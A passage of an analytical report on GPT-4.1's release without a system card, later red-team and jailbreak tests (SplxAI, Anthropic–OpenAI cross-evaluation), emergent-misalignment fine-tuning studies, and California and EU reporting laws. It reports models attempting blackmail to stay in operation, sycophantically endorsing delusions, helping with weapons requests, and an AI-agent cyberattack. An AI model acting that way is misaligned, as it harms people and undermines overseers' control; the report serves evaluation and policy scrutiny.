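Wang and colleagues, who had to write their own criteria to score companies on the commitments, recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them. They also suggest that companies could publish a progress report six months after signing. If OpenAI had published one in January 2024, the company would have had to say whether the commitments covered GPT-4 Turbo, and the public would have known more than a year before GPT-4.1 how OpenAI interpreted their scope.

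## What tests of GPT-4.1 found after its release

Later tests found two main weaknesses in GPT-4.1. It broke safety instructions written for GPT-4o more often than GPT-4o did, and it was more willing than several other models to help simulated users with harmful requests. A system card would probably have given developers some warning that their GPT-4o instructions might be less reliable, but it would have left out much of what Anthropic found about harmful requests.

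### SplxAI's finance chatbot

SplxAI published an early test, *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025), on 22 April, eight days after the release. It built a chatbot for the wealthy clients of an invented finance company and ran it on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It then attacked both versions with more than 1,000 scenarios in 11 categories, including phishing, harmful content, profanity and talk about competitors. It also put a fake administrator password in the chatbot's instructions to see whether users could extract it.

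SplxAI's main result was that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic or allow intentional misuse. GPT-4o completed about 9% of the requests unrelated to the chatbot's job, compared with nearly 30% for GPT-4.1.

The word "misuse" makes this sound worse than it is. SplxAI illustrates the difference between the two models with requests to write content, produce code, answer a trivia question and convert units. A bank doesn't want to pay for such answers, but they hurt nobody. The tests also covered more serious problems, such as leaks of confidential data, but SplxAI singles out only off-topic requests and intentional misuse as categories where the models clearly differed. A developer may still have good reasons to keep a chatbot on topic. An app for children, for example, might need to avoid subjects that would be fine elsewhere.

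SplxAI gives inconsistent figures for the gap between the two models. According to its summary, GPT-4.1 failed more than twice as many tests as GPT-4o with the chatbot's original instructions, and three times as many after SplxAI edited them. Later in the same post, it gives the threefold figure for the original instructions. GPT-4.1 did worse either way, but a company that switched models without changing its instructions might have seen failures closer to double than triple. The overall figure also depends on how many of the scenarios were harmless off-topic requests. SplxAI withholds the full list as intellectual property, so outsiders can't check the mix or repeat the test.

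SplxAI, which sells such testing, used its own products to strengthen the chatbot's instructions and to attack the chatbot. It published the instructions in full, so readers can check how much of the result is due to them.

### How much the prompts explain

The standing instructions that a developer gives a model are called a system prompt. SplxAI wrote three:

- an original prompt designed for GPT-4o, which it ran on both models
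- an edited version meant to follow OpenAI's advice on prompting GPT-4.1, which it also ran on both
- a new prompt written from scratch for GPT-4.1, which it ran only on that model

With the new prompt, GPT-4.1 rejected most of the attacks. The model had not changed, so the earlier prompts must have caused much of its poor results.

SplxAI explained its results by saying that GPT-4.1 follows explicit instructions closely but is worse than GPT-4o at inferring what a developer would not want. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, told CyberScoop that GPT-4.1 was great at specific tasks, but that "explaining 'everything else' explicitly is very hard". The explanation is plausible and fits OpenAI's description of the model as more literal.

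SplxAI's first two prompts both explicitly told the chatbot to decline off-topic requests, supplied a sentence for doing so, and gave a question about a Formula 1 race as an example of what to decline. GPT-4.1 still completed many off-topic requests, so in at least some cases it broke a written rule.

The edited prompt doesn't isolate the effect of following OpenAI's advice either. SplxAI made several rules more explicit, but it also removed a rule about treating users' messages with suspicion and a section on specific threats. Both models lost these instructions, but GPT-4.1 may have depended on them more.

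The new prompt replaced 15 separate directives with a short list of rules, repeated the list at the end and gave nine example exchanges instead of four. SplxAI tested and rewrote it many times. If SplxAI used the same attacks each time, the prompt may work less well against new ones. SplxAI also concentrated on security and did not measure whether the chatbot was still useful. The new prompt forbids financial advice, although SplxAI describes the chatbot as a financial adviser.

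The most useful addition to SplxAI's test would be GPT-4o with the new prompt. Without that comparison, the test can't show whether GPT-4.1 is as safe as GPT-4o when both have good instructions. The results are good evidence that a company could make its chatbot less safe by switching to GPT-4.1 and keeping the old prompt, but weak evidence that GPT-4.1 was a more dangerous model than GPT-4o.

OpenAI's launch announcement recommended explicit instructions, but SplxAI complained that the announcement did not mention that existing prompts might need changes. OpenAI explained this only in a later guide.

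### OpenAI's scores and Heidecke's claim

The scores in OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) should be the simplest way to check Heidecke's claim that GPT-4.1 did as well as GPT-4o on standard safety tests.

eWeek's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is 'Making AI Models More Secure'* (2025) summarized the hub on 19 May. It gave the range of scores across OpenAI's models, not a separate result for each one. In this table, 1 is a perfect score:

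| Test | What a high score means | Range across OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | The model avoids unsafe answers | About 0.99 for most, slightly lower for three older models |
| Harmless requests | The model answers them | 0.65 to 0.80 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | The model avoids unsafe answers | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| StrongReject, an academic set of jailbreaks | The model resists the most effective attacks | 0.23 to 0.85 |
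| System message against user | The model follows the system message | 0.50 to 0.85 |
| Developer against user | The model follows the developer | 0.15 to 0.77 |
| System message against developer | The model follows the system message | 0.55 to 0.93 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | The model answers correctly | 0.09 to 0.59 |
| PersonQA, questions about people | The model answers correctly | 0.17 to 0.70 |

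Heidecke's claim looks right for disallowed content. The three models that eWeek names as scoring below 0.99 are GPT-4 Turbo and two 2024 versions of GPT-4o, so GPT-4.1 must have scored about 0.99, slightly better than those versions of GPT-4o. But nearly every model did well on this test, so its scores barely distinguish them. OpenAI warned on the hub that older tests can stop showing meaningful differences as models improve.

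The ranges are too wide to show whether the claim holds for StrongReject or for conflicts between developer and user. The best and worst models were 0.62 apart on both, so two models within either range could behave very differently.

StrongReject scores are low partly because OpenAI counts only the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each question. eWeek concluded that OpenAI's models were robust against attacks written by people but remained susceptible to automated ones. Some of that difference may come from the StrongReject scoring method.

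On 27 August 2025, OpenAI reported on its joint exercise with Anthropic, which gave a better indication of how GPT-4.1 handled jailbreaks. OpenAI (2025) used 60 StrongReject questions, each with about 20 variations, to compare GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more susceptible to jailbreaks than the others. It noted that its system cards and the hub had already reported this, although only the hub could have done so for GPT-4.1, which had no card.

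The automatic grader made mistakes, which matter because each question's score depends on only about two of the 20 variations. OpenAI's staff reviewed many of the errors by hand and concluded that they explained most of the small gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models. The errors did not explain the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose lower robustness remained "extremely clear".

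Heidecke was probably right that GPT-4.1 was roughly level with GPT-4o on jailbreaks, though GPT-4o did not resist them well. SplxAI's results suggest that GPT-4.1 handled conflicts between developer and user worse than GPT-4o did, at least with prompts designed for GPT-4o. Both findings could be true if Heidecke's "standard" tests were mainly about harmful content.

OpenAI called the hub a snapshot and advised readers to consider its scores alongside the system cards, but GPT-4.1 had no system card.

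### Anthropic's tests in summer 2025

Anthropic tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini in June and early July 2025 for its half of the joint exercise, and compared them with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*.

Most of the testing was automated. According to a summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an AI investigator examined each model 50 times, in sessions of about 100 turns. Other agents built on Claude generated thousands of simulated conversations in unusual settings. Anthropic's researchers also hand-wrote fictional scenarios that gave a model the chance to do something harmful, such as blackmail someone.

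Anthropic found GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini "much more willing than Claude models or o3" to cooperate with simulated misuse. The three models gave detailed help with requests about drugs, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. The Guardian's *ChatGPT offered bomb recipes and hacking tips during safety tests* (2025) reported that GPT-4.1 had explained how to weaponize anthrax and make two illegal drugs.

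These examples are alarming, but they don't show how often GPT-4.1 gave such answers or whether the instructions would have worked. Anthropic was testing what a model would try to do. In a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, it said it did not assess how likely such opportunities were in real life or whether the model's actions would succeed. Detailed instructions can contain serious mistakes, and GPT-4.1 was well behind OpenAI's reasoning models in science.

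The Guardian's headline is also misleading because it names ChatGPT. Heise's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* explains that the companies tested the models through their APIs and switched off some of the safeguards around them. OpenAI's models tended to offer little resistance when Anthropic gave them a permissive system prompt.

These conditions make the results a poor guide to ordinary ChatGPT use. They better indicate what a malicious developer could do, because anyone with API access can write a permissive system prompt. But they probably overstate that risk too, because an ordinary developer could not switch off OpenAI's external safeguards as the two companies did for the test.

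Two other limitations matter less for GPT-4.1:

- Anthropic's test software was a poor fit for OpenAI's API, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, and o3 resisted misuse well in spite of this.
- Claude models did much of the summarizing and scoring, so they may have favored answers like their own. But Anthropic found o3 better behaved than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures, so any such bias can't have been overwhelming.

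VentureBeat concluded that reasoning models resist misuse and general chat models don't. Anthropic's results only partly support this, because o4-mini is a reasoning model but was among the models that cooperated more with misuse.

Anthropic also looked for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and found some in all the models. In the worst cases, some models first challenged a simulated user's delusional beliefs and then began to agree with them. This happened most often with GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own flagship, Claude Opus 4.

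In the hand-written scenarios, all the models would attempt blackmail to stay in operation if they had a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. Anthropic was not acutely worried about sabotage or loss of control with any of them, but it was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in every model except o3.

OpenAI said the findings on misuse broadly matched its own efforts to reduce disallowed content and that GPT-5, which it had released earlier that month, was significantly better.

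### Fine-tuned copies and emergent misalignment

Some results involve fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1, which developers can make through the API by training the model further on their own examples. In early 2025, the researcher Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

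*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and showed that training data other than code can cause it. Researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on wrong answers. This caused more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than obviously wrong ones.

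Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give the best comparison of GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned both models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers in different proportions. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and collected 100 answers to each. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds.

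| Insecure code in the training data | System prompt during the test | Misaligned answers, GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any share up to 90% | None | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| 20% | Similar to the coding tasks | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Similar to the coding tasks | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The fine-tuned models seemed almost harmless unless the test resembled their training. A company could therefore fine-tune GPT-4.1 on code that included some bad examples, run a standard safety test and wrongly conclude that nothing had changed. Some models still gave misaligned answers after further training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation.

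GPT-4.1 did worse than GPT-4o in each row. This is a little surprising because GPT-4.1 had written the helpful answers in the mixture, and Dubiński and colleagues expected such answers to work better on the model that wrote them. But they describe their setup as small-scale and artificial, and two OpenAI models are too few to show that newer models are generally more vulnerable.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models with copies fine-tuned on insecure code and, as a control, copies fine-tuned on secure code. Each version answered eight questions 30 times each, for 240 answers in total, and GPT-4o scored them. Alignment fell after training on insecure code in all four cases. The sample is modest and an AI grader can make mistakes, but the results make it unlikely that the problem is limited to GPT-4.1 or to OpenAI's models.

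### What a system card would have included

OpenAI's cards from early 2025 are a good guide to what one for GPT-4.1 would have included. This table gives a rough judgment for each of the later findings:

| Finding about GPT-4.1 | In a usual card of April 2025? |
|---|---|
| Scores for refusals, jailbreaks and conflicting instructions | Yes |
| More failures than GPT-4o with an old system prompt | Partly |
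| Cooperation with harmful requests in long simulated conversations | Probably not |
| Agreement with delusional users | Almost certainly not |
| Misalignment after fine-tuning on insecure code | Probably not |

The first row is the most certain, because OpenAI says on the hub that its system cards include the same tests. With a system card, developers would have had the scores at release, probably alongside GPT-4o's.

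The scores for conflicts between developer and user would have been the most useful to companies like the one in SplxAI's test. A score well below GPT-4o's would have been a warning, but a score close to GPT-4o's might have given them false confidence, because a single score can't show how much results vary with the prompt. SplxAI got poor results from GPT-4.1 with one prompt and good results with another.

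OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* offers fairly direct evidence that a similar card for GPT-4.1 would probably have missed what Anthropic found about misuse. In one of the card's tests of disallowed requests, o3 avoided unsafe answers 92% of the time and o4-mini 90%. Both scored 96% on requests about violent crime. These scores made the two models look about equally safe, but Anthropic later found o4-mini much more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse.

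A system card could have filled this gap with a section on outside red-teaming, like the one in the GPT-4.5 card. Testers with enough time and the ability to write their own system prompts might well have found the same weakness in GPT-4.1. But OpenAI decides how much time and access testers get, and it would have had little reason to arrange lengthy testing for a model it considered routine.

A system card in April 2025 would almost certainly not have included sycophancy evaluations, since OpenAI first published those with GPT-5 in August. Emergent misalignment was also new in April, and a card normally describes the model OpenAI ships, not versions that customers might fine-tune. OpenAI could still have warned developers who planned to fine-tune GPT-4.1, because the original research had already found the effect in GPT-4o.

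A system card could also have reported how capable GPT-4.1 was of helping someone cause severe harm, which the later tests did not establish. Anthropic found that the model would answer questions about biological weapons but did not measure whether the answers would help. A test like the one OpenAI ran with experts and novices for the GPT-4o card would have made it much easier to judge how serious Anthropic's finding was.

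## How reporting became partly a legal duty, 2025 to 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-4.1, no law required it to publish a safety report on the model. California and the European Union now require reports on some models, chosen mainly by how much compute was used to train them, so OpenAI can't exempt a model just by calling it "not frontier". A model like GPT-4.1 might still fall outside California's law, but outsiders couldn't easily check because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.1's training compute.

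### California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act

The act, also known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its full text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer.

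A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The White House commitments had no such deadline. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use, so an API release counts unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

Every report must include basic facts: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which include OpenAI, must also summarize:

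- their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- what else they did to follow their own safety framework

A company can put all of this in a system card, but a typical OpenAI card covers much more than the act requires. The act defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks or other serious crimes, or loss of control. The act doesn't require results on ordinary refusals, jailbreaks or bias. A committee analysis for the California Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

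The act also requires a report for a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model, but it doesn't define the phrase. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* instead requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company decides when a change is big enough, so the company sets its own test.

A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Violations include failing to publish a proper report, making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and breaking the company's own framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Companies can redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

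By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the frontier AI bills before it, though a federal law could still preempt California's act.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's threshold is ten times lower than California's. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Compute is less decisive than in California, though, because the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a company can argue that its model should be exempt despite exceeding it.

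The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. A company that follows its safety chapter submits a Safety and Security Model Report to the Commission's AI Office. The public may never see that report, because the code calls for a published summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company can therefore satisfy EU rules without telling developers who are choosing between models anything new about its model.

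The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. For models that were on the EU market before that date, such as GPT-4.1, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If training GPT-4.1 took more than 10^25 FLOP and OpenAI still offers it in Europe in August 2027, the company will have to meet the requirements for it more than two years after its release.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

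In May 2026, OpenAI published the framework that California requires, according to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also serves as the public summary of the company's safety framework under the EU code. It covers any model that meets either California's definition of a frontier model or the EU's definition of a model with systemic risk.

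OpenAI assesses these models for four kinds of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes three tiers of rising capability for each risk except manipulation. Including manipulation partly reverses OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

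For every model in scope, OpenAI says it documents the results in a model report, which it treats as California's transparency report. It also says it publishes details of the assessments "in system cards or in other reporting when a model launches". This commitment goes further than either law in promising the public some information about models that only the EU rules cover. But it doesn't guarantee a system card, since "other reporting" could be much shorter.

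The Preparedness Framework remains in use alongside the new document. OpenAI says the framework "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds", so it could still apply to a small model with a dangerous skill. OpenAI still decides for itself whether a model has a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level, as it did for GPT-4.1.

California requires OpenAI's new framework to describe how the company decides that a model is "substantially modified", but the framework contains no such test. The closest passages are about updating existing model reports under the EU rules. OpenAI says it would update a report if, for example, further training materially changed a model's capabilities in a way that undermined the report's earlier conclusion about risk. It also says it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. An outsider can't tell from either passage when a new version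 needs its own California report.

### Would a model like GPT-4.1 need a report today?

Suppose OpenAI released a new model today with the same abilities and training compute as GPT-4.1. The answer would depend on how much compute that was:

| Training compute | California | EU | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP or less | No report | No model report, unless the Commission designates the model | Not covered, unless the Commission designates the model |
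| More than 10^25, up to 10^26 | No report | Model report to the AI Office | Model report, and public details at launch |
| More than 10^26 | Public transparency report by release | Model report to the AI Office | Model report, and public details at launch |

There seems to be no published estimate of GPT-4.1's training compute. Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates training compute, looked for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP partly by their test scores. It looked for scores at least as high as the lowest among models known to exceed that level, such as the original GPT-4. GPT-4.1 was much stronger than GPT-4 and would easily meet this standard. It therefore probably used more than 10^25 FLOP, but this isn't proof, because a developer can get high scores with less compute by training a model to imitate a stronger one.

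GPT-4.1 is less likely to have exceeded 10^26 FLOP. The first model above that level in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, two months before GPT-4.1. GPT-4.5, released the same month as Grok-3, may also have exceeded it. Interconnects estimated that GPT-4.5 took ten times GPT-4's compute, which would be more than 10^26 FLOP if GPT-4 took more than 10^25. GPT-4.1 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5.

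GPT-4.1 therefore seems most likely to belong in the middle row. If so, California would not require a report on a similar model today. The AI Office would receive one, and OpenAI would have promised in its own framework to publish some details at launch. It is unclear whether California could enforce that promise. A large developer must comply with its framework, but the act requires the framework only for models above 10^26 FLOP.

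The smaller versions would need separate calculations. GPT-4.1 nano is the most likely to fall below both thresholds, but thousands of companies could still build on a model like it.

OpenAI's legal duties could also depend on how it made the model, even if the model's abilities were the same. If OpenAI continued training GPT-4o, the compute total under California's act would include the compute for GPT-4o. If it trained a new model on GPT-4.5's answers, the total might not include the compute for GPT-4.5, because the act doesn't mention distillation.

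OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, before California's act took effect. The act requires a report only when a company deploys a new or substantially modified model, so OpenAI can keep selling that version there without one.

### What a compute threshold settles

California's law uses a compute threshold, which removes most of the ambiguity in OpenAI's reason for not publishing a card. The legal duty doesn't depend on whether GPT-4.1 was weaker than o1, better at repairing software or about to be overtaken by o3, or on whether a rival has launched a model. A developer can work out before release whether its model is above the threshold, and releasing a stronger model first doesn't remove the duty.

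But outsiders usually can't do the same calculation. Stanford CRFM gave OpenAI zero points on training compute disclosure in its assessment of o3 and o4-mini. If OpenAI released a model without a report and said it was below 10^26 FLOP, its customers would have to trust that claim, much as they did in April 2025. The Attorney General could investigate, which is an improvement, but would first need a reason to suspect a violation.

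Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, which counts only the final training run. Yet OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 medium overall and treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry. A threshold set between the two would have covered the older model and missed the one with the more serious rating. (The two ratings come from different versions of the Preparedness Framework, but High was the more serious level in both.)

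Another problem is that the number of models above a fixed threshold keeps growing. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The White House commitments have the same problem if their frontier is fixed at July 2023. California partly addresses this by requiring its Department of Technology, from 2027, to recommend each year whether to update the definitions, taking into account whether people outside a company can verify that a model is covered.

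Raising the threshold would keep the law focused on the largest models, but it would still leave out popular models below it. The legislature acknowledged in the act that models "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed. Neither law requires OpenAI to warn businesses about more ordinary weaknesses, like the one SplxAI found when it ran old instructions on GPT-4.1.

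### What OpenAI has published since GPT-4.1

OpenAI has published safety documents for many later releases that looked no more like frontier models than GPT-4.1 did. The table shows its main language models and several smaller or updated ones:

| Release | Models | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o3-mini | System card |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | System card |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, mini and nano | None at release; some scores a month later |
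| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | System card |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | Reference to the o3 card |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, mini and nano | System card, with smaller models in an appendix |
| October 2025 | Update to GPT-5 | Addendum |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | Addendum |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | System card |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | System card |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 mini and nano | Addendum |
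| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | System card |
| June and July 2026 | GPT-5.6 preview and GPT-5.6 | System cards |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | System card |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | System card, with a later addendum |
| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | Addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | System card |

The closest parallel to GPT-4.1 is GPT-5.4 nano, which OpenAI released on 17 March 2026. It was available only through the API and cost $0.20 per million input tokens. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes it as a model for simple, high-volume tasks. It was not the company's best model, but OpenAI's launch announcement referred readers to a system card addendum covering it and GPT-5.4 mini.

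These addenda can be short and still useful. In the GPT-5.1 addendum, OpenAI referred readers to the GPT-5 card for most of the safeguards and gave new results for disallowed content, jailbreaks and image inputs. It reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment, hateful language and disallowed sexual content. It also said, based on tests of nearly finished versions, that GPT-5.1 had no plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, whereas it published no such statement with GPT-4.1.

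OpenAI has even documented changes that most users might not notice. In an addendum on sensitive conversations, it compared the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 and reported that accuracy on a test of short factual questions fell from 46% to 44%.

OpenAI has also addressed API access separately. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents, OpenAI published the GPT-5.5 card on 23 April 2026 and added information about API safeguards the next day. It released the model through the API on 24 April as well.

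The record is incomplete. OpenAI's changelog also lists models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, from September 2026, but it doesn't mention system cards even for models that had them, so it can't show whether OpenAI skipped any. The releases in the table still show that GPT-4.1 didn't set a general rule for smaller models or for models sold only through the API.

California's law can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI published the GPT-5 card before the governor signed the act and the GPT-5.1 addendum before it took effect. The EU duties had begun to apply five days before GPT-5 came out, and the criticism of GPT-4.1 may also have played a part. California's law does seem to have influenced later cards. The July 2026 card for the voice models GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini has footnotes on terms of use, how to contact OpenAI and supported languages. These match items on California's list, and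 few readers would otherwise look for them in a safety report.

### Complaints under the California act

The best-known complaints against OpenAI under the act come from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, and concern models for which OpenAI did publish system cards.

#### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released this coding model in early February 2026 and rated it High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project claimed that, because of this rating, the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to add safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI had not added them before release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

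OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It had not found such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on indirect tests and the judgment of experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify this in the model's system card.

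This defense has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and the Midas Project argued that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone. Second, OpenAI explained its reading of the rule in the same document it used to justify the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote on X that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher says in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account, that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

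The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Without a ruling, the complaint doesn't establish a violation, but it does show a practical benefit of system cards. Gallagher points out that OpenAI announced safeguards in the card's introduction and acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. If OpenAI had published no card, as with GPT-4.1, the group would have had much less evidence.

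The same complaint might be harder to bring now. OpenAI has since named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law, so promises made only in the Preparedness Framework may no longer be binding. The newer document describes risk tiers but doesn't attach particular safeguards to them. Gallagher criticizes Anthropic for similarly putting detailed voluntary commitments in one document and vaguer legal ones in another.

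#### Missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three more violations, over GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had published system cards for all three, but Forlini reported that none of them assigned the risk tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework. The Midas Project was especially concerned that OpenAI had published no assessment of loss of control.

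OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit the regulations. It had published results under that framework, including a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity.

The complaint looks fairly technical for cybersecurity and biology. The third cyber tier closely resembles the Preparedness Framework's Critical level, and the second biological tier resembles High, so a reader can roughly convert between the tiers and the framework's levels. OpenAI's promise to use tiers also applied only "where appropriate and practicable".

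The complaint is stronger on loss of control. The Preparedness Framework covers AI self-improvement, which is only part of that category. If OpenAI assessed the wider risk, California's act requires a summary of the results in the transparency report. If it didn't, OpenAI needs to explain how that is consistent with its statement that it estimates loss-of-control risk under the new framework. OpenAI's best answer is that it described most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, but that is a better defense for omitting a tier than for omitting an assessment.

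Even a successful case might not cost OpenAI much, since three violations at the maximum penalty would come to $3 million. Gallagher thinks penalties of this size do little to deter a company valued at $730 billion, and wants independent checks and minimum standards that companies don't write themselves. She also cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who takes the opposing view that the law's flexibility is arguably a strength because the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to choose the best standards.

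#### The Attorney General's lawsuit

California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 15 November 2026. The suit accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The suit is not about a missing report. It centers on a cyberattack in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days.

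The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. An unfair competition claim can rest on violations of other laws, so the caption doesn't rule out a role for SB 53. But a transparency report would have helped little here, because it is due only when a company deploys a model to others. Large developers send summaries of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 exempts these summaries from public records requests. In August, after the attack, OpenAI said that California's rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

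The suit also tests Kelley Drye's argument that consumer protection law can hold AI companies to their voluntary promises. California alleges that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure testing were misleading. If the state wins on that point, companies will have more reason to make sure their published safety claims are true. They might also publish less where no law requires a report.
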